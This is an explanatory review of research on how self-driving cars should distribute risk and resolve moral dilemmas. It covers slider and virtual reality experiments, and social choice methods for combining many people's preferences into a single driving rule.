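None of these participants shared the risk. To find out how people choose when they do, Krügel and Uhl surveyed 1,807 people in Germany in December 2021 for their 2024 article. The sample matched the population by age, sex and federal state, but only people who correctly answered two questions about the task could take part.

Each participant saw one of 29 traffic situations, in which a yellow self-driving car travelled between two other road users. The participant could move the car sideways in 99 steps to wherever they thought it should drive. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with that vehicle more likely, and red bars on the screen showed the probability of hitting each one. The total probability of a collision was very small and lowest in the middle. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and the yellow car could not hit both vehicles.

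The other cars carried between one and five people. In some situations the yellow car was empty, and in others participants imagined sitting in it. The researchers also showed mirror images of the two-car situations so that a preference for one side of the road would not distort the results.

When the yellow car was empty and the other two cars carried one person each, participants placed it almost exactly midway between them. When the numbers differed, they moved it away from the fuller car on average, in every situation and its mirror image. They accepted a higher chance of some collision to lower the chance of the worse one. The researchers' regression implies a modest shift of about nine of the 99 steps when going from equal numbers to five people against one.

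Participants who imagined themselves in the yellow car also moved it away from the fuller one, although this raised their own risk of dying. Their shift was about a quarter smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. A smaller shift would also not necessarily mean that they were protecting themselves. With five people in one car and one in the other, a collision kills five people or one if the yellow car is empty, but six or two if the participant is on board, so avoiding the fuller car matters less in relative terms. Krügel and Uhl therefore also compared situations with the same death tolls, such as two against one with the participant on board and three against two without. They again found no significant difference, but the margins of error were wide enough that a fairly large one remains possible.

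Passengers might have moved the car without realising that this increased their own risk, so the researchers invited some participants back to check. They asked 51 of them to place the car where the passenger's risk of a collision was lowest, and the average position was almost exactly in the middle. Another 57 were asked to pick the safer of two pictures, and 88 percent did so correctly. When asked in words, 92 percent of the whole group knew that the middle was safest.

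Participants' average position is limited evidence of their understanding, because people who placed the car at random would also average near the middle. The published margin of error implies that individual answers typically missed by about 12 steps, more than the nine-step shift in the main study. But random placement would have scattered the answers more than twice as widely, so most of these participants had roughly the right idea. The questions with pictures and words confirm this more directly.

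### How much were the passengers giving up?

Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risk than about certain death, and that the social dilemma may therefore be less severe in ordinary traffic. They compare this to someone who may be willing to rescue a child from a burning building if the rescuer has a chance of surviving, but not if the rescuer is certain to die.

The design of the task made altruism cheap. Let q be the chance of hitting either vehicle when the yellow car is in the middle. Suppose that moving towards the emptier car multiplies the chance of hitting it by m and divides the chance of hitting the fuller one by m. The passenger's own risk is then

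q × (m + 1/m)

With five people in one car, one in the other and the participant in between, the expected number of deaths is

q × (2m + 6/m)

In the middle, where the passenger is safest, m is 1, the passenger's risk is 2q and expected deaths are 8q. If the car moves until m is 1.2, the passenger's risk rises by less than 2 percent while expected deaths fall by 7.5 percent. Someone who wanted to minimise deaths would keep moving the car until m reached about 1.7, where the passenger's risk is 15 percent higher than in the middle. A small average shift could therefore reflect altruism that would disappear if it put the passenger at greater risk.

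In the study by Bonnefon and colleagues that revealed the social dilemma, participants approved of sacrificing passengers even when they imagined themselves on board, and were selfish only when they thought about which car to buy. The German participants decided where the car should drive, which is a moral question. They did not choose between buying a car that drives in the middle and buying one that moves towards the emptier vehicle. Their answers therefore show that people's moral views hold up when they picture themselves as passengers, but not that they would buy a car that acts on those views.

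Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with real money, so that participants lose some of it whenever "their" car has a collision. This would show whether people accept a personal loss, although losing a few euros is very different from risking death. It would be just as useful to offer people two cars that differ only in how they distribute risk and ask which they would pay more for.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries with different cultural backgrounds. In every country, the vast majority considered both the probability and the severity of an accident, rather than simply minimising the probability. The researchers report that the balance between the two hardly differed from country to country and that the social dilemma disappeared everywhere. They conclude that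 the world could agree more easily on how cars should distribute risk than on whom they should hit in a crash.

The study makes it unlikely that the earlier result was specific to Germany. The contrast with crash dilemmas is less convincing, because the risk studies mostly avoid the most divisive features. In the Moral Machine, players in every country wanted to save more lives, and the clusters of countries differed mainly over features such as age, sex and status. If a slider study put an elderly person on one side of the road and a child on the other, countries might disagree in the same way.

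### When the risk to the driver is large

People may become less willing to protect others as their own risk grows. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments on Mechanical Turk in which participants were asked to program their own self-driving car for an emergency in a tunnel. The car could swerve into the wall and endanger the participant, or continue and endanger five pedestrians. The danger was a stated chance of serious injury, including death.

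In the first experiment, 94 people made this choice with the same risk on both sides, at five levels from 10 to 90 percent. Continuing was expected to injure five times as many people at every level, so the level should not matter to someone who wants to minimise injuries. But participants became less willing to swerve as the risk rose. The effect was small, though Krügel and Uhl found nothing similar when they made the risks to other people a hundred times smaller. The obvious explanation for the difference is that de Melo and colleagues' participants were in the car.

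The second experiment varied the two risks separately. Its 276 participants swerved more often when the pedestrians' risk was high and less often when their own was high. They tended to swerve when their own risk was low.

In the third experiment, 111 people could set a threshold for the pedestrians' risk, above which the car would swerve. Someone minimising injuries would set it at a fifth of the driver's risk, because there were five pedestrians, while someone who ignored the numbers and protected whoever was in greater danger would set it equal to the driver's risk. De Melo and colleagues report that the average threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it, so on average participants would swerve for pedestrians who were in less danger than the driver. But the researchers counted "always swerve" as a threshold of 0 and "never swerve" as 100, so the average mixes people with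 fixed rules and people who weighed the risks, and it may describe few of them.

De Melo and colleagues also examined the social dilemma as a game between four car owners. In their example, each owner gets 16 points if all four program their cars to hit the wall and 8 points if all four choose the pedestrians. If only one owner chooses the wall, that owner gets 4 points. Game theory predicts that selfish owners will all choose the pedestrians, and some philosophers have concluded that the state should set the rule for everyone.

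The fourth experiment tested whether people behave this way when the driver's risk is 90 percent. Some of the 200 participants read that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, and others read that few had. The first group chose the wall more often, but many in the second group chose it too. So people's willingness to take a risk seems to depend partly on whether others do the same.

A law that applied to all cars would give buyers that assurance, but Bonnefon and colleagues found that regulation made people much less willing to buy. The two results may be compatible, because de Melo and colleagues' participants already had a car and only had to program it. People might be willing to follow a common rule in a car they already own and still prefer not to buy one subject to that rule.

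### When nobody knows the odds

All these experiments told participants the probabilities or showed them on a screen. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) compared situations with known probabilities to ones in which a probability is unknown, in two studies with 1,638 participants in total. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes the first study. A car could stay in its lane and perhaps hit a pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit a bystander. The chance of a collision was 20, 50 or 80 percent.

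More participants wanted the car to swerve as the risk to the pedestrian rose. But when the risk to the bystander was unknown, participants preferred the car to stay in its lane even if it had an 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian. Expected harm would justify this preference only if they thought swerving was at least as likely to hit the bystander. It seems more plausible that many treated staying in lane as a default and wanted a clear reason to depart from it.

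Staying on course had the weakest effect of the nine attributes in the Moral Machine, perhaps partly because players knew all the outcomes. Meder and colleagues' participants preferred staying in lane when they could not tell which option was safer. Davnall gives similar advice for a different reason, arguing that braking in a straight line is physically safer.

This matters for the slider studies too, because a real car often has only a rough estimate of how likely it is to hit each vehicle. A person who moves the yellow car towards the emptier vehicle when red bars show both risks might leave it in the middle if the bars were removed. We can't tell from the existing results, because the display included the bars.

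### What the slider leaves out

Every collision on the slider was fatal, so severity meant the number of deaths. Most real collisions injure people or damage vehicles without killing anyone, so a car also needs a way to weigh injuries against deaths. Making every collision fatal also removed the main reason to give cyclists more room, which is that they are more easily hurt. German participants gave a lone cyclist only marginally more space than a car with one person in it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The eight-country study likewise found no extra consideration for cyclists beyond their greater vulnerability. Neither result means that people want cars to pass cyclists more closely.

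The slider also presents each manoeuvre as a single event, but a designer sets a rule for an entire fleet and has to answer for all the collisions it causes. If a change of lane position adds a collision risk of one in ten million and cars make the manoeuvre a billion times, it will cause about a hundred extra collisions. People might judge the same rule differently if they saw how many deaths it would cause and prevent over a year, and researchers could test this by describing it both ways.

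*Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) included everyday situations that were not meant to be deadly. Its 204 participants, mostly students, rated how relevant ten considerations were to a car's decision, from 1 to 5. The study mainly compared two formats, so some participants saw drawings and others saw animations. In a critical situation, the car's brakes failed in front of two pedestrians. In a low-risk one, an empty car drove down a narrow road with a pedestrian on each pavement, one of them in a wheelchair, and had to choose its position on the road.

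Participants gave physical harm an average rating of about 4.6 in the critical situations and 3.7 in the low-risk ones. The rating for damage to the car was higher in the low-risk situations, rising from 2.0 to 3.8 among those who saw drawings and from 2.3 to 3.1 among those who saw animations. Car damage, which is hardly relevant when someone is about to die, thus mattered more to participants when the danger was lower. But they never had to trade physical harm against car damage, so the ratings do not show how much risk to a pedestrian they would accept to avoid a repair bill.

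Participants also disagreed about which situations were dangerous. Only 60 percent of those who saw drawings, and 50 percent of those who saw animations, classified the low-risk situations as non-critical. Many people apparently assumed their own probabilities because none were stated, so two participants who gave different ratings may have imagined different risks rather than held different values.

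## Do people choose differently in virtual reality than on paper?

Drivers have to act within seconds while looking at the people who may die, unlike survey respondents, who can take their time to make a judgment. Several research teams have therefore had participants drive a simulated car, usually while wearing a virtual reality headset, to test whether they do what survey respondents say a car should do. Nobody is in danger, so the results are still stated preferences, even though participants express them by steering.

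Two psychological theories give reasons to expect virtual reality to change people's choices, but in opposite directions. Joshua Greene argues that people reject harmful acts through a quick emotional response and count the lives at stake through slower reasoning, so a short deadline should make them less willing to sacrifice one person for several. Fiery Cushman argues that people attach value to acts (pushing someone is bad) and, separately, to the outcomes they foresee, so seeing five people about to die could make them more willing. A simulated drive has both a deadline and a vivid scene, so the two effects could cancel out.

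### The first simulated drives

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) recruited 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference, for *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. Participants drove down a suburban road, changing lanes with the arrow keys. An obstacle appeared out of fog in each lane, and participants had either four seconds or one second to choose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups. The screen went black just before impact.

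The researchers fitted essentially a Bradley–Terry model, with extra terms for the lanes, and called each obstacle's score its "value of life". When drivers had four seconds to decide, the model predicted 91.6 percent of their choices. A model that distinguished only broad categories, such as animals and people, predicted 91.2 percent, so the high accuracy comes mainly from easy choices, such as hitting an object instead of a person, and is weak evidence of which person drivers prefer to save.

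In some trials one lane was empty, so hitting the obstacle in the other lane was almost certainly a mistake. Drivers did this in 2.8 percent of such trials when they had four seconds and in 12 percent when they had one. With one second, the model's accuracy fell to 80.8 percent. If drivers made mistakes equally often in all trials, the extra mistakes would account for about three quarters of that fall. Mistakes are probably more common when both lanes contain people, so they could explain all of it. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that algorithms may be better than humans at deciding under time pressure. A machine would make fewer of these mistakes, but this is true whichever rule it follows.

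*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) tested 189 drivers on a wider range of dilemmas. When drivers had to choose between hitting one adult and hitting a group, 7 of the 189 hit the group if it had two or six adults, and 12 did if it had four. Drivers also spared the young at the expense of the old. They might have spared children because children are shorter, so the researchers added kneeling adults. Drivers hit kneeling adults less often than standing ones, but still preferred to spare the child.

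Most drivers mounted the pavement and hit one person there to save a group in the road, and they did so more consistently when the group had three or more people than when it had two. The researchers had expected drivers to protect people on the pavement, who have not accepted the risks of the road, but being on the pavement made little difference.

In the last set of dilemmas, drivers could save two to seven pedestrians only by driving over a cliff. About half were willing to do so no matter how few people it saved. In the researchers' best-fitting model, drivers generally switched to self-sacrifice between four and five pedestrians. But some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone. One had driven into the pedestrians to stop the car, expecting injuries but no deaths, so drivers like him were not choosing between the outcomes the researchers intended.

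*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018) discusses the same driving data. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, lists the two publications separately and describes their findings as consistent. This agreement is expected because both publications use data from the same 189 people.

### Headset or screen, picture or text

None of these drivers answered the same dilemmas on paper. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, made the comparison directly in two studies. Participants chose which of two figures to spare, and the researchers varied how the choice appeared. The "scene" version showed a rendered road from the driver's seat. The "text" version replaced the road with words and simple markers on a grey background, even for participants who wore a headset.

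| Condition | People | Time limit, scene | Time limit, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, headset | 43 | 4.0 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Study 1, desktop screen | 42 | None | None |
| Study 2, headset, slow | 93 | 4.0 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Study 2, headset, fast | The same 93 | 1.2 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

Everyone saw both scenes and text. In the first study, each participant made 20 choices in each format, some involving a dog, goat or boar. The second study had seven choices per condition and left out the animals so that more choices would be between people.

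Across the conditions, participants saved women in about 60 percent of cases, children in about 90 percent and the elderly in about 10 percent. The differences between conditions were small by comparison. The ranking by age and sex matches the Moral Machine's, so forced-choice results on these features do not depend on cartoon pictures or unlimited time.

The format had its clearest effect on choices about the elderly. In the second study's logit model, being elderly had a weight of −6.9, and showing a scene instead of text raised it by 4.6. The first study estimated a rise of only 1.8, which could be due to chance. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that people who read the word "elderly" learn nothing about a person except their age. But some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly figures from other adults in the scene, so they may have misjudged some ages. The advantage of children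 did not shrink, as it should have if realism made people care less about age in general.

The comparison between headset and desktop is less informative. The desktop participants had no deadline, so the effect of the headset can't be separated from that of the time limit, and opposite effects could have cancelled out. The estimates are also imprecise. The weight on youth was 9.5, and the headset with its deadline could have changed it by between −2.3 and +4.4. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that virtual reality and text measure very similar things. Their data support this for the order of preferences, but the strength of the age preference could still differ considerably.

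The choices were also mostly easy. When nine in ten answers favour the child, any effect of changing the format is hard to detect. The format might matter more for close calls, where people's answers are already less stable.

### What a deadline does

In the second study, the short deadline weakened the preferences about age. The weight on youth fell by 3.0 and the weight on being elderly rose by 2.5. The preference for women probably weakened too. We would expect all of these changes if people made more mistakes. Participants stayed in their lane no more often than before, so they were not simply too slow to press a key. The researchers cannot tell whether participants misidentified the figures, pressed the wrong key or had no time to weigh the choice.

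Pucci and Gagliardi summarise this result as a fall in utilitarian choices, but each lane contained a single figure, so no choice could save more people than another. They also describe an experiment with 32 people in a driving simulator, which is easier to misread as showing such a fall. Drivers had two seconds to respond and poor visibility. Only 43 percent spared a group of five pedestrians when there was one pedestrian on the other side, and 62.5 percent did so when the other side was empty. Hardly anyone would deliberately hit five people when the other side was empty, so the experiment mostly measured driving skill.

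Four seconds seem to be enough for simple choices. Participants without a time limit answered within the four-second windows in 72 percent of text trials and 82 percent of scene trials. Time limits longer than four seconds can still affect harder choices. In another experiment in the review, 60 people on a virtual mountain road had either 5 or 30 seconds to choose between their own life and a pedestrian's, and those with less time sacrificed themselves more often. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* found a similar effect in its online studies.

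### The man on the footbridge

In dilemmas that don't involve traffic, people can answer very differently in virtual reality than on paper. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) tested the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one man to his death saves five people. The 40 participants were mostly female psychology students. Half read a description of the dilemma, and 20 percent of them called pushing the man morally acceptable, while 10 percent said they would do it. The other half stood behind the man on a virtual bridge and could push him with a joystick, and 70 percent did. Both groups had ten seconds to answer. A second study with 60 members of the public found almost the same gap.

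Later experiments used versions of this task. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, participants pushed against a robotic device. *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* compared people who had drunk alcohol with people given a placebo. The table adds two experiments from Pucci and Gagliardi's review.

| Experiment | People | Pushed in virtual reality | Endorsed pushing in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, students | 40 | 70% | 20% |
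| Francis and colleagues, public | 60 | 63% | 10% |
| *Simulating Moral Actions*, robotic device | 40 | 54% | 41% |
| *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, placebo group | 16 | 75% | 25% |
| Comparison of a push with a gesture (push version) | 82 in both versions | 53% | 18% |
| Comparison of people's reasons | 107 | 43% | 31% |

The gap is in the same direction every time, but it ranges from 12 to 53 percentage points. With samples this small, some of that variation is chance.

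Francis and colleagues favour Cushman's explanation that seeing the five people makes their deaths weigh more heavily than the act of pushing. The experiment on people's reasons fits this explanation, because participants in virtual reality more often mentioned the people involved, while those who read the text more often mentioned consequences for themselves. However, in a follow-up, the researchers who compared a push with a gesture made the victims' deaths more vivid and found no significant change in people's choices.

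The virtual version also differed from the text in ways unrelated to immersion. A voice told participants that they could push the man and added "do it now, but it is your choice". They had also just practised pushing a virtual object. Francis and colleagues checked whether the joystick itself encouraged pushing by having 20 people answer written dilemmas with a joystick and 20 with a keyboard. They found no difference, which rules out an effect of the device but not of the voice or the practice.

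### Why driving and pushing give different results

In the footbridge dilemma, a person can refuse to push anyone and let the trolley run on. Virtual reality seems to make people less willing to refuse. Sütfeld and colleagues' drivers did not have that option, because the car would hit one of the two figures whatever they did. Text and headset participants in that study also performed the same task, choosing whom to spare, whereas Francis and colleagues compared a verbal judgment with a simulated act.

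Pucci and Gagliardi's review supports this explanation only in part. In the Switch dilemma, which involves no pushing, virtual reality usually made less difference. But Patil and colleagues found that 95 percent of choices in the simulation saved the larger group, compared with 76 percent in text. Their 40 participants viewed three-dimensional graphics on an ordinary screen, so a headset cannot explain the gap. The differences were larger among participants who read the text first.

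We have fairly good evidence that people choose to spare children over the elderly both in surveys and in simulators. We have less reason to assume that their choices would also match on whether a car should swerve into a bystander to save others, because that question is more like the footbridge dilemma. Researchers could test this by giving Faulhaber and colleagues' pavement dilemma to one group as text and to another as a simulated drive.

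### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

A simulation can also show people an accident from the viewpoint of someone who isn't driving. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) had 184 people watch accidents through a headset as a passenger, an observer or a pedestrian in one of the two groups at risk. Participants saw the car endanger each group in turn and said which action was more acceptable. The car had a human driver for some participants and drove itself for others.

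Perspective had no significant effect when the choice was between two groups of pedestrians. Most participants, including those standing in the car's path, preferred that the car endanger one person on the pavement rather than two in the road. They also preferred that it endanger adults rather than children, even when there were twice as many adults.

When the car could save two pedestrians only by endangering its two occupants, the researchers' model puts the probability of choosing to do so at 99 percent if that meant hitting a parked van, but 53 percent if it meant a cliff. Passengers were much less willing than others to accept the cliff, with odds about a fifth of the observers' odds. For example, if 60 percent of observers accepted it, only about 22 percent of passengers would.

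However, people do not always choose in their own interest. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* notes that in earlier research with abstract scenarios, most people favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they took the passenger's perspective. In Kallioinen and colleagues' dilemma about children and adults, observers were among the least confident in their answers, even though they had nothing at stake.

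### From the driver's seat to the programmed car

Most participants in Sütfeld and colleagues' 2019 studies were undergraduates, and the average ages were 23 and 21. Researchers can use such samples to test whether a headset changes answers, but not to estimate what share of the public would spare a child. Many of the other experiments in Pucci and Gagliardi's review had fewer than 70 participants. The review also counts the online experiments by de Melo and colleagues as virtual reality, so the category isn't limited to headsets.

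The simulated drives also forced a choice, because drivers could not brake and could only decide which lane to take. Someone who thought age should not count could have stayed in their lane, which would save the child about half the time. Since participants saved children in about 90 percent of cases, at most a fifth of the choices could have been made this way. That is well below the support for ignoring age in the surveys that offered an impartial answer. The instruction to pick whom to spare may have discouraged drivers from treating staying in their lane as a neutral option.

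Greater realism would not remove all of these problems, and it raises an ethical one. Some methodologists argue that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a simulation they experience as real. On that view, the case for running an experiment weakens as its virtual killings become more realistic.

For designers of self-driving cars, the most important limitation of the virtual reality experiments is that participants drive the car instead of setting its rule. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies suggesting that people want humans and machines to make similar choices. Kallioinen and colleagues also found that people judged the two largely alike, although they wanted self-driving cars to minimise harm somewhat more than human drivers. But they also describe a study by Luzuriaga and colleagues that compared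 people programming a self-driving car with people driving in a simulator. The programmers were more willing to endanger the car's occupants to save pedestrians. A carmaker that copied the drivers' choices would therefore protect passengers more than people want when they set the rule beforehand.

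## Whose choices count, and how are they combined into one rule?

Suppose a survey has avoided every problem described so far, and its participants understood the question, were free to abstain and would give the same answers next week. A designer who wants to build their preferences into a machine must still decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them into one rule. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

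The designer has to answer these questions before collecting any data, so more data cannot settle them. The designer could ask the public who should have a vote, but would first have to decide whom to ask. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which men had to vote for. He concludes that designers cannot avoid making ethical judgments by leaving the ethics to society.

### The public, the people affected and experts

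The usual argument for consulting the public is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Another is that a crowd judges better than an individual because individual mistakes cancel out. Baum sees a tension between the two arguments. Anyone who claims that crowds get better results needs a standard of what counts as better, and that standard cannot come from the crowd. In practice, "the public" tends to mean whoever answered, and many of the Moral Machine's respondents were young, educated men. Elections usually leave out children, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15.

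Consulting only the people affected by self-driving cars would still mean consulting almost everyone. In Baum's example, driving faster saves a car's occupants time, while driving more slowly saves energy and reduces pollution for everybody else. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how the car was programmed. If a car learns its driving style from its occupants, everybody else has no say. Some of them, such as future generations, cannot answer a survey, so somebody has to guess their views.

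The third option is to use experts' choices. Anderson and Anderson trained a system on the judgments of professional ethicists. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that ethicists notoriously disagree and that their intuitions do not differ much from other people's. To show that ethicists judge better, we would already need to know the right principles, and then we could apply those instead. This is a good objection to treating ethicists' intuitions as data, but it does not apply to experts who know facts the public lacks, such as how likely a collision at a given speed is to be fatal.

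### Measuring and combining views

On measurement, Baum argues that people do not have a single, consistent set of ethical views for a survey to find. He imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car trained on her driving would learn to speed, while one trained on her questionnaire answers would learn to save energy. Either lesson could be taken as her true view. The surveys on whether self-driving cars should ignore age have the same problem.

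Some theorists would rather measure what people would want after careful reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views, because philosophers sometimes follow an intuition to an extreme conclusion. David Benatar, for example, argues that having children is wrong.

Combining views can be difficult even when everyone's ranking is clear. Suppose one person ranks three outcomes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every outcome loses to some other outcome. This is Condorcet's paradox, after the French theorist who described it in 1785. A designer can avoid it by also counting how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, but then has to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

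### From 1.3 million voters to one set of weights

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system of this kind from Moral Machine data. They intended it only for dilemmas that a car has no technical way to avoid and that the law does not settle. The system has four steps.

1. *Collect comparisons.* The researchers used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 players, whom they call voters.
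2. *Fit a model to each voter.* They described each outcome by 23 features: how many of each of the 20 characters it involves, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. They then fitted a random-utility model with normally distributed noise to each voter's answers, which gave the voter a weight for every feature.
3. *Average the weights.* If the average voter's weight on a girl is 0.6, the combined model gives a girl a weight of 0.6. The researchers did this in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
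4. *Choose.* The car computes the utility of each available outcome with the averaged weights, leaving out the noise, and picks the highest.

Each voter gets one model, so someone who answers a hundred dilemmas has no more votes than someone who answers thirteen. The Moral Machine's average marginal component effects (AMCEs), by contrast, pool all the answers.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish moral aggregation, which combines different values and uncertainties, from social aggregation, which deals with disagreement about values. They argue that work on aligning AI with human values often relies on social aggregation without making this explicit. The voting system does both, since its second step weighs one voter's concerns against each other and its third weighs voters against each other. Either step could produce a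 bad decision. For example, if a voter follows a threshold that the linear model cannot express, a better voting rule will not help.

### What the formal guarantees cover

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Under the Borda count, each voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. Under Copeland's rule, the winner is the outcome that beats the most others in head-to-head votes. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to show that their car's choice would not depend on which rule they adopted, so they proved two properties.

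The first condition is *swap-dominance efficiency*. Outcome A "swap-dominates" outcome B if every possible ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A then has clearly better support, so an efficient rule never lets B win unless A wins too. Almost any reasonable voting rule meets this condition. In the averaged model, the outcome with the highest utility swap-dominates all the others, so every efficient rule ranks it first or tied for first.

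The second property, *stability*, means that removing losing options does not change the winner. If a car would choose A from five possible manoeuvres and two of the others become impossible, a stable system still chooses A. The Borda count is not stable for every set of votes. If half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v, then x wins. If u and v drop out, y wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the votes come from their averaged model.

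Both guarantees apply to the averaged model, which treats voters as sharing one set of weights and differing only by random noise. Real populations can contain opposed groups, and then voting rules may disagree again. The researchers suggest that a mixture of several models might represent society more accurately, but say their theory would not apply to it.

The reported accuracy measures how often the averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda count over the individual voters' models. In 3,000 test cases, the two agreed 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 percent when there were ten, so averaging loses little information compared with letting the individual models vote. These figures do not measure how well the models predict people's choices, and the researchers say they could not test whether the system picks what the actual voters would have picked.

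Averaging can go wrong because consistent people get larger weights than erratic ones. In a made-up example, 60 people choose A over B 84 percent of the time, which corresponds to a utility difference of +1 in this model. Another 40 choose B 98 percent of the time, which corresponds to −2. The average is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

so the car picks B. But most people usually choose A, and A would also receive 51 percent of the individual answers. The high agreement in the test suggests that such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data.

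The problem is greatest for people with what Baum calls protected values, which they refuse to trade off against anything else. If someone always spares pedestrians who obey the law, whatever else is at stake, a larger weight on lawfulness always fits their answers better, so no finite weight is the best one. The analyst has to limit the weight, and the limit determines how much influence this person has.

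### Learning about individuals from their group

Each voter answered only about 14 questions, fewer than the number of weights to estimate, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this may be too few for accurate models. They ran simulations with 20 voters, ten features and five options, in which they knew each voter's true weights. The fitted models produced the right collective choice 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent of the time with 100. With 30 comparisons, doubling the number of features lowered accuracy to 74.6 percent, while doubling the number of voters instead raised it to 89.3 percent. A large electorate therefore makes up for some of the errors in individual models, but only if those errors are not all in the same direction.

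Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) address the shortage of answers by estimating individual and group weights together in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They assume that the weights of people in a group, such as a country, are normally distributed around the group's average. Each person's answers therefore help to estimate the group's average and the other members' weights. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, this method predicted Moral Machine answers more accurately than fitting each voter separately.

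The method can make dissenters look more conventional than they are. Suppose the average weight on youth in a group is +1, and one member's few answers suggest a weight of −1. If the error in that figure has three times the variance of the real differences between members, the best estimate is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.5, which implies that this person favours the young. This is a sensible guess about someone who has answered few questions, and it hardly matters to a designer who only needs the group average. But a designer who counts these estimates to find out how many people disagree with the majority could get too low a number.

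### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what happens when a population contains two groups that want different things. To keep the math simple, they assume that everyone in a group has the same weights and can report them directly. They treat each group's weights as an arrow with one coordinate per feature. Only the arrow's direction affects how the group ranks outcomes, so the angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree, from 0 degrees (they always agree) to 180 degrees (they never agree).

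The following arithmetic applies their formulas to a minority of 30 percent and a majority of 70 percent. The arrows have equal length, and the cases point evenly in all directions, so no combination of differences between outcomes is more common than another. The two groups then disagree in a share of cases equal to the angle divided by 180. Within those disputed cases,

share won by the minority = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

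Suppose the majority cares only about protecting pedestrians over passengers, and the minority cares only about protecting people who obey the law. Each group gives its one concern a weight of 1. Their arrows are 90 degrees apart, and they disagree in half of all cases. The averaged weights are 0.7 on pedestrians and 0.3 on lawfulness. The arrow for these averages lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's, so the minority prevails in 23.2 / 90, or about 26 percent, of disputed cases.

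Now suppose the minority mainly wants to protect passengers. Its weights are −0.87 on pedestrians and 0.5 on lawfulness, which puts the arrows 150 degrees apart. The average is

- pedestrians: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.87) = 0.44
- lawfulness: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The averaged arrow is now only 18.8 degrees from the majority's, so the minority prevails in 18.8 / 150, or about 12.5 percent, of disputed cases. Most of what the minority wants directly opposes what the majority wants. That part shortens the averaged arrow without turning it towards the minority. As the groups disagree more, the minority prevails in a smaller share of disputed cases, even though it still makes up 30 percent of the population.

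Counting disputes may make averaging look somewhat worse than it is. In the 90-degree example, the minority wins when the difference in lawfulness is more than 7/3 times the difference in protection for pedestrians. The minority has the most at stake in these disputes, relative to the majority. It might accept winning only a quarter of the disputes if they were the ones it cared about most. This defence of averaging weakens as the groups move further apart, because a minority directly opposed to the majority loses every dispute, including those it cares about most.

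### When people answer strategically

The calculation assumes honest answers, but people who know how the system combines their answers may do better by exaggerating. In the 90-degree example, the majority does not care about lawfulness. If it claims to want priority for lawbreakers, with a weight of −0.43, and lowers its weight on pedestrians to 0.90 to keep the arrow the same length, the average weight on lawfulness becomes

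0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0

The rule then gives weight only to pedestrians, as the majority wants. The minority cannot gain by exaggerating in return, because its answer already shifts the average as far as 30 percent of the population can.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. A pure-strategy equilibrium is a pair of answers, one from each group, where neither group could do better by changing its own. Whenever one exists, the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of 30 percent, an equilibrium exists if the groups disagree by less than about 155 degrees. Beyond that, each side always has a reason to change its answer in response to the other's.

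They argue informally that group members do not need to conspire, as long as they know the size of each group and the direction of the average. Such manipulation seems unlikely on an anonymous website, because one player among 1.3 million hardly affects the average and would have to answer many dilemmas falsely but consistently to misstate a weight. A few dozen representatives of organisations who know each other's interests could do this much more easily.

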